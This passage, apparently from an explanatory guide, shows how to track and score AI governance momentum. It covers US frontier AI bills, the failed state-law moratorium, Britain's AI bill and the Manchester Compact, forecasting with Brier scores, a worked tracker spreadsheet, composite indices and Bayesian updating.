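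A committee chair largely decides whether a bill gets a hearing and a vote. Hearings on AI in general, like the witness counts, show little more than interest, whereas a hearing on a particular bill means somebody is working on it. Approval in committee is real progress, but a bill can still stop there. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that eleven AI bills cleared House committees in the summer of 2026 and that none had reached the House floor by September 17.

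Both chambers of Congress must pass the same text, so a companion bill in the other chamber saves time. Sponsors can also attach a proposal to a bill that Congress can hardly refuse to pass, such as the annual defence policy act. This helps a proposal that would lose a vote on its own, though opponents may threaten to hold up the whole package.

The president's stated view matters because he can veto bills, but it can go out of date quickly. According to Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, the Trump administration had mostly tried to block state AI safety laws, but its statements showed a "remarkable shift" after Anthropic announced its Mythos model in April 2026. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) still described Trump in September as opposed to regulation.

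News that a bill is "gaining momentum" deserves less weight than any of these signs. On September 10, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators from both parties might introduce a safety bill as early as the following week. Four days later, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) described a Senate draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the federal government block unsafe models and override state AI laws. Meanwhile, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reported that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal were pressing for a vote on their own bill.

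*Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) says that as of October 9, a reported bill by Senate majority leader John Thune and Democrat Amy Klobuchar still appeared to be a long way from a deal. Thune has more control over the Senate's schedule than anyone else, so if his bill was stuck, the obstacle was probably disagreement over the text, not a lack of floor time.

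### The failed moratorium and the retreat from preemption

In May 2025, the House passed a budget bill that included a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation. The moratorium's supporters chose this kind of budget bill because it needs only a simple majority in the Senate. But the Senate's Byrd rule excludes provisions whose effect on the budget is merely incidental, and a ban on state laws looked vulnerable. The Senate Commerce Committee therefore rewrote the moratorium so that states would have to comply with it to get federal broadband money, as Transformer's *The moratorium fight continues* explained.

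The rewrite dealt with the procedural problem, but political opposition remained. Republican Senator Marsha Blackburn negotiated a shorter, five-year version with Ted Cruz, the committee's chair, then withdrew her support. On July 1, 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium.

That count exaggerates the opposition to preemption. Cruz himself voted to remove the provision once the deal had collapsed, and Republican leaders tried to revive preemption in December 2025. They failed to put it in the defence act, and Trump turned to the executive order against state AI laws. As that order required, the White House sent Congress legislative recommendations in March 2026. It asked for a federal law to displace state AI laws it considered unduly burdensome, with exceptions for matters such as child protection, and advised against creating a new federal AI regulator.

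Later proposals included progressively less preemption. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of nearly 300 pages called the Great American AI Act. It would have displaced state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Bullock thought it was the best federal framework for frontier AI safety so far, but harmful on balance because its preemption was so sweeping. Chip Roy, a conservative Republican from Texas, also objected, calling federal preemption a "non-starter" (Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*).

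Seven weeks later, Obernolte and Trahan introduced the part on frontier models as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act. Policy Gradients, a policy newsletter, explained that it would override only new state laws on outside audits, incident reports and risk disclosures for frontier models. None of the three main federal proposals of December 2026 would displace stronger state laws. This change is partly due to who wrote the proposals, since four of their five lead sponsors are Democrats, and the September Senate draft shows that preemption still had support.

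### Three proposals in December 2026

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the revised FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and a draft of the SAFE AI Act. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones.

| | Revised FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
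| Main requirement | Evaluation, without binding federal safety standards | Government approval before release | Compliance with government safety standards |
| Who tests the models | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Lead sponsors | Trahan (Democrat) | Senator Adam Schiff (Democrat) | Representatives Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer (Democrats), Celeste Maloy (Republican) |
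| Progress by December 4 | Revised text released in November | Introduced on December 3 | Discussion draft released on December 2 |

The FRONTIER Act shows why a tracker should record sponsors separately for each version of a bill. The July version, H.R. 9925, had three sponsors from each party (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026)). Capitol Releases also recorded outside support, including from the head of Fathom, which promotes a market of independent verifiers. A new Under Secretary of Commerce would have licensed those verifiers and had 180 days to write the main rules (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *FRONTIER Act section by section* (2026)).

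In November, Trahan released a stricter version that made the federal rules a minimum states could exceed and added a category of catastrophic risk for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors (Hashim, Irwin and Ford 2026, in *Policy can still work on short timelines*). Obernolte is still in talks but has not formally backed it. The revision is good evidence of what Trahan wants from the next Congress, but it probably made the bill less likely to pass. A database that carried over July's sponsors would wrongly suggest that the bill's chances had improved.

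MONITOR is the only one of the three with a full licensing system. Hashim and colleagues think it would formalise the Trump administration's current approach. Their view fits the export controls that took two Anthropic models off the market in June 2026, but not the text of Order 14409, in which Trump expressly declined to authorise mandatory licences.

The SAFE draft would give officials the most control. Government testers would examine models before companies used them, even internally. Developers would be liable when their models take unintended actions against third parties. The regulator could also require companies to set and keep to limits on how fast capabilities grow, or to maintain a specified level of human oversight, which would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research. The Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety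 Legislation* (2026) also lists civil penalties for violations. Maloy's stated reasons for backing the draft were milder than its text. She cited clear rules, an outside check on companies' work and room for Utah to set its own safeguards.

Hashim and colleagues' main objection to SAFE is that most of its measures, apart from the emergency power to halt a model, would start only after 18 months. This delay is also a political problem, because if Trump signed the bill after July 2027, most of its duties would begin under his successor, who would appoint the people enforcing them.

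None of the three is likely to pass in its current form before this Congress ends on January 3, 2027. Pending bills lapse on that date, so for a few weeks in January a tracker will show less federal legislation on frontier AI even if nobody has changed their mind. After that, the developments to watch are whether Maloy stays on a formal SAFE bill, whether Obernolte returns to FRONTIER and whether any senator introduces a companion to either.

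### Scoring a forecast

Forecasts of legislation are more useful when they give a probability than when they call a bill "likely". Forecasters enter probabilities directly on platforms such as Metaculus. On prediction markets such as Kalshi and Polymarket, they trade contracts that pay a dollar if an event happens, so a price of 12 cents implies a chance of roughly 12 per cent. Prices for unlikely events in the distant future tend to be a little high, because betting against an event priced at 5 cents ties up 95 cents for years to earn five.

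The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, measures how far forecasts were from what happened:

Brier score = average of (forecast − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect score is 0, and someone who always answers 50 per cent gets 0.25.

In July 2025, Carnegie Endowment (2025) researchers named California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Michigan's AI Transparency Act as the most significant recent state bills on frontier AI. By the end of that year, governors had signed the first two but not the third. Suppose one forecaster had given each bill a 15 per cent chance of becoming law, roughly the average for state bills, and another had given them chances of 80, 50 and 20 per cent.

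First forecaster: (0.85² + 0.85² + 0.15²) ÷ 3 ≈ 0.49

Second forecaster: (0.2² + 0.5² + 0.2²) ÷ 3 = 0.11

The first forecaster used a sound average, but for the wrong group of bills. Experts had already picked these three from over a thousand, and bills picked this way plausibly do better than the rest. Three cases are too few to show how much better, and passing a bill is harder in Congress than in California's legislature.

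A very low score can also be weak evidence of skill when the event is rare. A forecaster who gave every bill in Congress in 2023 and 2024 a zero chance of becoming law would have scored about 0.02 without reading any of them. To show skill, forecasts of rare events have to score better than simply predicting the base rate every time.

Poor wording can spoil a forecast even when the scoring is otherwise sound. "Will Congress pass an AI law in 2025?" would have resolved yes in May of that year because of the TAKE IT DOWN Act. That act makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones, but it has no rules for frontier developers. "Will California pass SB 1047?" could reasonably be resolved either way, because the legislature passed the bill in 2024 but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. A question about whether Trump would sign an order on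 frontier AI by the end of May 2026 would have resolved no, although he signed one two days later.

A better question would be "Will a US federal statute that requires developers to have frontier models tested before release become law by December 31, 2027?" It specifies the instrument, the duty and the date, but it would still need a definition of "frontier" and a named source to settle disputes. A yes wouldn't mean that any developer had to do anything by that date, because an enacted law may never take effect, as happened with Colorado's 2024 act.

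### Britain's AI bill and the Manchester Compact

In Britain, the Labour Party's 2024 election manifesto promised "binding regulation" for the few companies that develop the most powerful AI models. In the King's Speech that July, which sets out a government's legislative plans, the new government said it would seek to establish appropriate legislation, but none of the bills it listed was dedicated to AI. The Guardian reported in February 2025 that ministers had delayed the plan, partly to stay in step with the Trump administration.

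British Prime Minister Andy Burnham has focused on diplomacy. On September 22, 2026, he said Britain would use its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to broker a global agreement on AI (Stanciuc (2026), in *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*). Stan (2026), in *'Rise to this moment'*, noted the next day that Trump rejects global AI rules. At home, the government was struggling to agree on how far its rules should go and even which risks they should address, according to Breese (2026), in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*.

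The agreement was named the Manchester Compact on November 30. It would call for human intervention, incident reporting and independent safety checks, according to EconoTimes' *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (2026). The day before, the heads of the government's AI Security Institute wrote to Burnham that there was no reliable evidence that current techniques could keep more capable systems safe (Faisal, *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight*, 2026). Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reported on December 2 that the government still wants international agreement before the domestic bill, despite pressure from Parliament for stronger oversight.

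More than two years after the King's Speech, Britain has a respected testing institute but no statute that gives it power over developers. The government has a case for seeking international agreement before legislating, because the largest developers are mostly American and a British law alone might only lead them to release their models elsewhere first. But the plan makes a domestic promise depend on other governments, including one that opposes the idea, and Britain itself declined to sign the Paris summit's declaration in 2025. A Compact would also probably be a political declaration, with no direct legal force over any company.

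An observer can test whether the government has a good reason for waiting by checking whether it drafts a bill or consults on one before the G20 summit. Neither step requires anyone else's agreement, and a government that meant to legislate after the summit would probably take both during 2027. If it has taken neither by the end of the summit, the chance of a British AI law before the next general election, due by August 2029, should fall sharply, regardless of what the leaders sign there.

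## Combining the measures in one tracker: a worked example

The test for Britain's AI bill works only if someone writes down in 2026 what should happen by the end of 2027, and later checks whether it did. A spreadsheet is enough, and one person can maintain it if every government action gets one row with the same twelve fields.

| Field | What to enter |
|---|---|
| Date | The day officials signed the text or, for agency and EU rules, the day it entered into force |
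| Jurisdiction | The country, state or union |
| Instrument | Order, statute, regulation, guidance or voluntary commitment |
| Direction | +1 tighter, 0 neutral or mixed, −1 looser, compared with the law on the day before |
| Who is bound | Companies, agencies or no one |
| Scope | The models, companies or activities that the text covers |
| Deadline | The next date on which someone has to act, or the last one missed |
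| Status | A term from a fixed list, such as "adopted", "in progress", "in force" or "overdue" |
| Evidence | The document or event that supports the status |
| Enforcement step | The furthest step so far, from a request for information to a fine |
| Last checked | The date of the latest look |
| Official text | A link to the official register |

The tracker needs separate fields for status and evidence because the evidence that a measure is "done" may be a published document or only a press officer's word. Whoever maintains the tracker should also trace each claim to its origin. AI Law Wiki's *News March 11 2026* (2026) repeats a mistaken report from another page on the same site that the Commerce Department had published its evaluation of state AI laws, so the two pages that turn up in a search should count as one source.

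Existing databases offer parts of this format. AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026), an entry on the recommendations the White House sent to Congress in March, labels the text as proposed, not enacted, gives the date of the copy, and links to the official source. It also warns that a machine wrote the summary and no editor has reviewed it yet. Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation (2025/0359) including cybersecurity requirements* lists the policy area, the instrument, the regulated activity and the level of government, but those fields don't show whether the law became tighter or looser.

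### Where to look, and how often

| Register | What it contains | How often to check |
|---|---|---|
| Federal Register | US executive orders, agency rules and notices | Weekly |
| White House website | Memoranda and voluntary agreements that may not reach the Federal Register | Weekly |
| Congress.gov | Federal bills, their versions and sponsors | Weekly while Congress sits |
| State legislatures' websites | State bills and enacted texts | Monthly, but weekly near the end of a session |
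| EUR-Lex | The EU's Official Journal and consolidated laws | Monthly |
| legislation.gov.uk and Parliament's bills page | British statutes and bills | Monthly |
| Cyberspace Administration of China's website | Chinese rules and enforcement campaigns | Monthly |
| Court dockets and regulators' press pages | Lawsuits, investigations and fines | Monthly |

Email alerts can do much of this work. The keeper should also recheck each line the day after its deadline and at least once a quarter, because agencies seldom announce missed deadlines.

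For American orders, the tracker should link to the PDF, because only official editions provide legal notice. The Federal Register states this on its web page for the December 2025 order on state AI laws, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

### Eight actions from December 2025 to December 2026

The example includes only new texts. Enforcement under an existing law would go in that law's line. California's lawsuit against OpenAI is therefore left out, since it rests on two old general statutes that have no line here.

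| No. | Date | Jurisdiction | Instrument | Direction | Who is bound | Scope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | December 11, 2025 | US | Order 14365 | −1 | Agencies | State AI laws |
| 2 | December 19, 2025 | New York | RAISE Act (statute) | +1 | Companies | Models above 10^26 operations; more duties above $500 million in revenue |
| 3 | May 14, 2026 | Colorado | SB 26-189 (statute) | −1 | Companies | Automated tools for decisions about jobs, loans and similar matters |
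| 4 | June 2, 2026 | US | Order 14409 | +1 | Agencies | Models that pass a secret cyber test |
| 5 | July 27, 2026 | EU | Digital Omnibus (regulation) | 0 | Companies | Mainly high-risk AI systems |
| 6 | August 10, 2026 | EU | Regulation on evaluations and proceedings | +1 | Companies | General-purpose models |
| 7 | September 29, 2026 | US | White House accord (voluntary) | +1 | No one | Six companies' frontier models |
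| 8 | November 19, 2026 | US | Export rule (regulation) | 0 | Companies | Advanced chips and remote computing power |

The second half of each line describes what has happened since. "Last checked" here is the date of the latest evidence.

| No. | Deadline | Status | Evidence | Enforcement step | Last checked | Official text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | March 11, 2026 | Overdue | Task force exists; no sign of Commerce's evaluation | Justice Department backed xAI in two lawsuits | September 30, 2026 | 90 FR 58499 |
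| 2 | January 1, 2027 | Adopted, not in effect | Amended text | None possible yet | March 27, 2026 | New York State Senate |
| 3 | January 1, 2027 | Old duties repealed, new ones pending | Signed text | None | May 14, 2026 | Colorado General Assembly |
| 4 | August 1, 2026 | Reported complete, not verifiable | Companies reviewed an unpublished text | None possible | September 9, 2026 | 91 FR 34565 |
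| 5 | December 2, 2027 | In force | Official Journal | None known | July 27, 2026 | Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 |
| 6 | None | In force | Official Journal | Requests for information under the AI Act | October 2026 | EUR-Lex |
| 7 | December 31, 2026 | In progress | White House published deadlines | None possible | December 3, 2026 | White House website |
| 8 | None | In force | Federal Register | None known | November 19, 2026 | 91 FR 74970 |

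Some entries require judgement. Order 14365 counts as looser because it aims to remove state rules, though it has not repealed any. The law firm Baker Botts told clients that state laws already in effect, including California's and Texas's, remained fully enforceable unless a court acted. Order 14409 counts as tighter because it builds the government's capacity to test models, although section 3 does not authorise licensing. As for its status, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups were still asking Trump to publish the framework on September 9.

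### A simple momentum score

The simplest score for governance momentum adds up the directions, each multiplied by a weight:

momentum = sum of (direction × weight)

The first version gives every action a weight of 1. The second weights each action by its binding force, giving 1 to actions that bind companies, 0.5 to those that bind only agencies and 0.25 to voluntary ones. The third weights actions equally again but counts only verified ones. An action is verified if public evidence, beyond an official's statement, shows that a legal change has taken effect or that an agency has delivered the main thing the president asked for.

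| Action | Direction | Weight for binding force | Direction × weight | Verified? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order 14365 | −1 | 0.5 | −0.5 | No |
| RAISE Act | +1 | 1 | +1 | No |
| Colorado SB 26-189 | −1 | 1 | −1 | Yes |
| Order 14409 | +1 | 0.5 | +0.5 | No |
| Digital Omnibus | 0 | 1 | 0 | Yes |
| EU procedural regulation | +1 | 1 | +1 | Yes |
| White House accord | +1 | 0.25 | +0.25 | No |
| Export rule | 0 | 1 | 0 | Yes |
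| Total | +2 | | +1.25 | 0 (verified actions only) |

Grouping the same actions by level of government shows what changes:

| | US federal | US states | EU | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | +1 | 0 | +1 | +2 |
| Weighted by binding force | +0.25 | 0 | +1 | +1.25 |
| Verified actions only | 0 | −1 | +1 | 0 |

With equal weights, the federal government and the EU tie for first place. Weighting by binding force puts the EU clearly ahead. If only verified actions count, the states' score turns negative and the total falls to zero. A journalist could truthfully report either that AI rules tightened over the year or that they didn't change on balance.

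The verified score is also biased, because it counts repeals sooner than new duties. A repeal is complete as soon as it takes effect, whereas a new duty may take a year to start and longer to check. Colorado's repeal of its 2024 act therefore counts already, but New York's RAISE Act does not. The verified total will rise by one when the RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, although that rise will not reflect any new government decision.

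The zeros are also doubtful. Besides its delays and new prohibitions, the Digital Omnibus eases requirements for some businesses, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. An independent guide to the AI Act, *Digital Omnibus on AI*, counts eleven changes and notes that nothing already in force was rolled back. A company that sells hiring software would say the omnibus loosened the AI Act, but for a frontier developer it arguably tightened the act, because it strengthened the AI Office without delaying the developer's own duties.

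The next table changes one choice at a time.

| Change | Equal weights | Binding force | Verified only |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | +2 | +1.25 | 0 |
| Code the Digital Omnibus as looser | +1 | +0.25 | −1 |
| Code the Digital Omnibus as tighter | +3 | +2.25 | +1 |
| Code the export rule as tighter | +3 | +2.25 | +1 |
| Leave out Colorado's act | +3 | +2.25 | +1 |
| Give New York's amendment its own line | +1 | +0.25 | 0 |

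Each change is defensible. In practice, the export rule only tightened controls, because the part it repealed already had no practical effect. Colorado's act barely concerns frontier developers.

The New York row counts the act and its amendment separately, a method that works well for other purposes. *Beyond Falsehoods 2026* (Abbas, Chesterman and Putra, 2026) uses it in a database of 409 laws and policies on false and harmful information, recording every amendment separately and linking it to the original so that researchers can tell a country's first law from later revisions. But in a momentum score, New York's act would count +1 and the amendment that cut its fines −1, giving the state the same zero as a state that had never legislated.

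Opposite actions can also cancel out when one follows the other. If the export controls on two Anthropic models in June 2026 are entered as +1 and the models' later return to the market as −1, the score is the same as if neither had happened.

### What composite indices measure

Statisticians call a number like this a composite indicator. The OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), written with the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, sets out ten steps for building one. The first is to develop a theory of what the number is supposed to measure. Later steps include testing how much the result depends on the weights and other choices, and making sure that users can break the number down into its components.

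The handbook leaves open whether to combine indicators into a summary figure. Some researchers think such a figure can capture something real and will attract the attention of journalists and policymakers. Others would stop at a list of indicators because they consider the weights arbitrary. For eight actions, the list is the better choice because anyone can read eight lines in a minute or two. A summary is more useful when the table is too large to read, as it is for most published AI indices.

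| Index | Coverage | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Global Index on Responsible AI | 135 countries | Policies, civil society's involvement and supporting conditions, from a human rights perspective |
| AGILE Index | 40 countries | AI governance, including legal frameworks, institutions and safeguards |
| Government AI Readiness Index | 195 governments | Whether a government is able to use AI for the public's benefit |
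| OECD.AI Index | National governments | AI capabilities and progress on the OECD's AI recommendation |

These descriptions come from the indices' publishers, the World Economic Forum's *Turning measurement into momentum so agile governance can keep pace with AI* (2025), and a comparison of methods in *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026). The OECD also has a technical paper on its index (2026). All four indices mainly describe where a country stands, whereas momentum is about change over a period, and none is specifically about frontier AI.

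*Global Index on Responsible AI 2026* (Adeleke, Adams and colleagues, 2026) gives each policy document up to 16 points, 12 of them for its type. A guideline gets 7 of those 12 and a draft gets 1. For some types of document, a binding version earns only one point more than a non-binding one, whereas in the momentum score above, a text that binds companies counts four times as much as a voluntary promise. Both scales are judgements, and the index's scale would be of little help to a reader who thinks legal force matters a great deal.

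Policy makes up 60 per cent of a country's score on this index, supporting conditions 30 per cent and civil society 10 per cent. One of the supporting conditions is the share of electricity from low-carbon sources. When Adeleke and colleagues left out one indicator at a time, countries' ranks changed most when they dropped this one. The electricity share doesn't show whether a developer has to test a model, though it may well belong in an index of responsible AI.

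Adeleke and colleagues thoroughly tested how their choices of method affect the rankings. The United States ranks 27th, but its rank runs from 21st to 33rd across variants of the method. China ranks 42nd, with a range from 40th to 72nd. These ranges exclude each country's highest and lowest result. Adeleke and colleagues also state that the index doesn't directly assess whether policies work.

Schwab and colleagues also compiled a composite score in which general AI legislation earns 10 points when fully enforced, 6 once adopted and 4 while pending. A pending bill therefore gets two-thirds as many points as an adopted law, although most bills fail. Another of their rules, which is worth copying, gives an EU member state the higher of its national and EU scores, not the sum, so the AI Act doesn't count twice.

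Prabhakar and colleagues' framework is closer to what a tracker needs. They score a dated collection of official texts, cite a provision for every score and keep legal force separate from the amount of detail. If a search finds nothing, evaluators can enter "not scorable" instead of zero. The framework covers only what governments provide on paper, and it still needs to be tested by having several evaluators score the same texts to see whether they agree.

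### How far one signal should move a belief

A momentum score can't be converted into a forecast. To forecast an event, an observer has to estimate how much more likely an action would be if the event were coming than if it weren't.

Suppose that on June 1, 2026, the day before Trump signed Order 14409, an observer gave a 20 per cent chance that the United States would require developers to have frontier models tested before release within two years. Suppose also that an order like this one is twice as likely if such a requirement is coming as it is if none is. By Bayes' rule:

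- odds before the order: 0.20 ÷ 0.80 = 0.25
- odds after it: 0.25 × 2 = 0.50
- probability after it: 0.50 ÷ 1.50 ≈ 33 per cent

Binding testing is now more likely than before, but the odds are still two to one against it.

An observer could estimate the factor of two from past cases by collecting technologies for which governments considered compulsory testing and counting how often a voluntary scheme came first. If voluntary schemes preceded 6 of 10 compulsory regimes, and also appeared in 9 of 30 cases where testing never became compulsory, the factor would be 0.6 ÷ 0.3 = 2. These figures are invented, and AI has far too few real cases for this calculation. The Biden White House's voluntary commitments of July 2023 came three months before an order that required developers to report their test results. Britain has a testing institute that depends on companies' consent, and still has no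 statute.

Without a good set of cases, the observer must estimate both probabilities directly. A government that plans to require tests needs the tests and the staff first. But a government that wants to avoid a requirement may also set up a voluntary scheme to show that it is doing something.

The observer should judge the order as a whole, including the shortened access period and the disclaimer of mandatory licensing. If the chance of such an order is 30 per cent when compulsory testing is coming and 25 per cent when it isn't, the factor is 1.2 and the estimate rises only to 23 per cent. A factor of 3 would raise it to 43 per cent. An observer who sees the order mainly as a substitute for regulation might choose 0.5, which lowers the estimate to 11 per cent. Observers who write down their factors can see where they disagree.

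### Counting one decision once

An observer can easily become overconfident by counting one decision several times. In May 2026, according to GigaLaw's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House*, three companies agreed to let the Commerce Department's testing centre evaluate early versions of their models. The order followed in June, the framework in August and the accord in September. An observer who started at 20 per cent and doubled the odds for each of these four events would reach 80 per cent.

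That calculation treats the four steps as independent. If they largely carry out one decision by the White House to work with developers voluntarily, the later steps were predictable after the first. The factor for the order should then be how much more likely the order was, *given the May agreements*, if compulsory testing was coming than if it was not. With a factor of 2 for the agreements and 1.1 for each later step, the combined factor is 2 × 1.1 × 1.1 × 1.1 ≈ 2.7. The estimate rises to 40 per cent, half of what it would be if the steps were treated as independent.

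The keeper can give the same letter to all spreadsheet lines that come from one decision. News reports about an action belong in its evidence field and don't need their own factor. The 20 per cent estimate must also date from before the first action in the group, because an estimate made in late May would already reflect the agreements.

The accord is the hardest of the four to classify. It began with a draft from Meta, so it did not simply carry out the White House's earlier decision and may need a separate factor. That factor could be above 1, because the companies remained open to legislation. It could also be below 1 if Congress accepts outside auditors in place of government tests. In that case the accord would add to the momentum score while making binding tests less likely.
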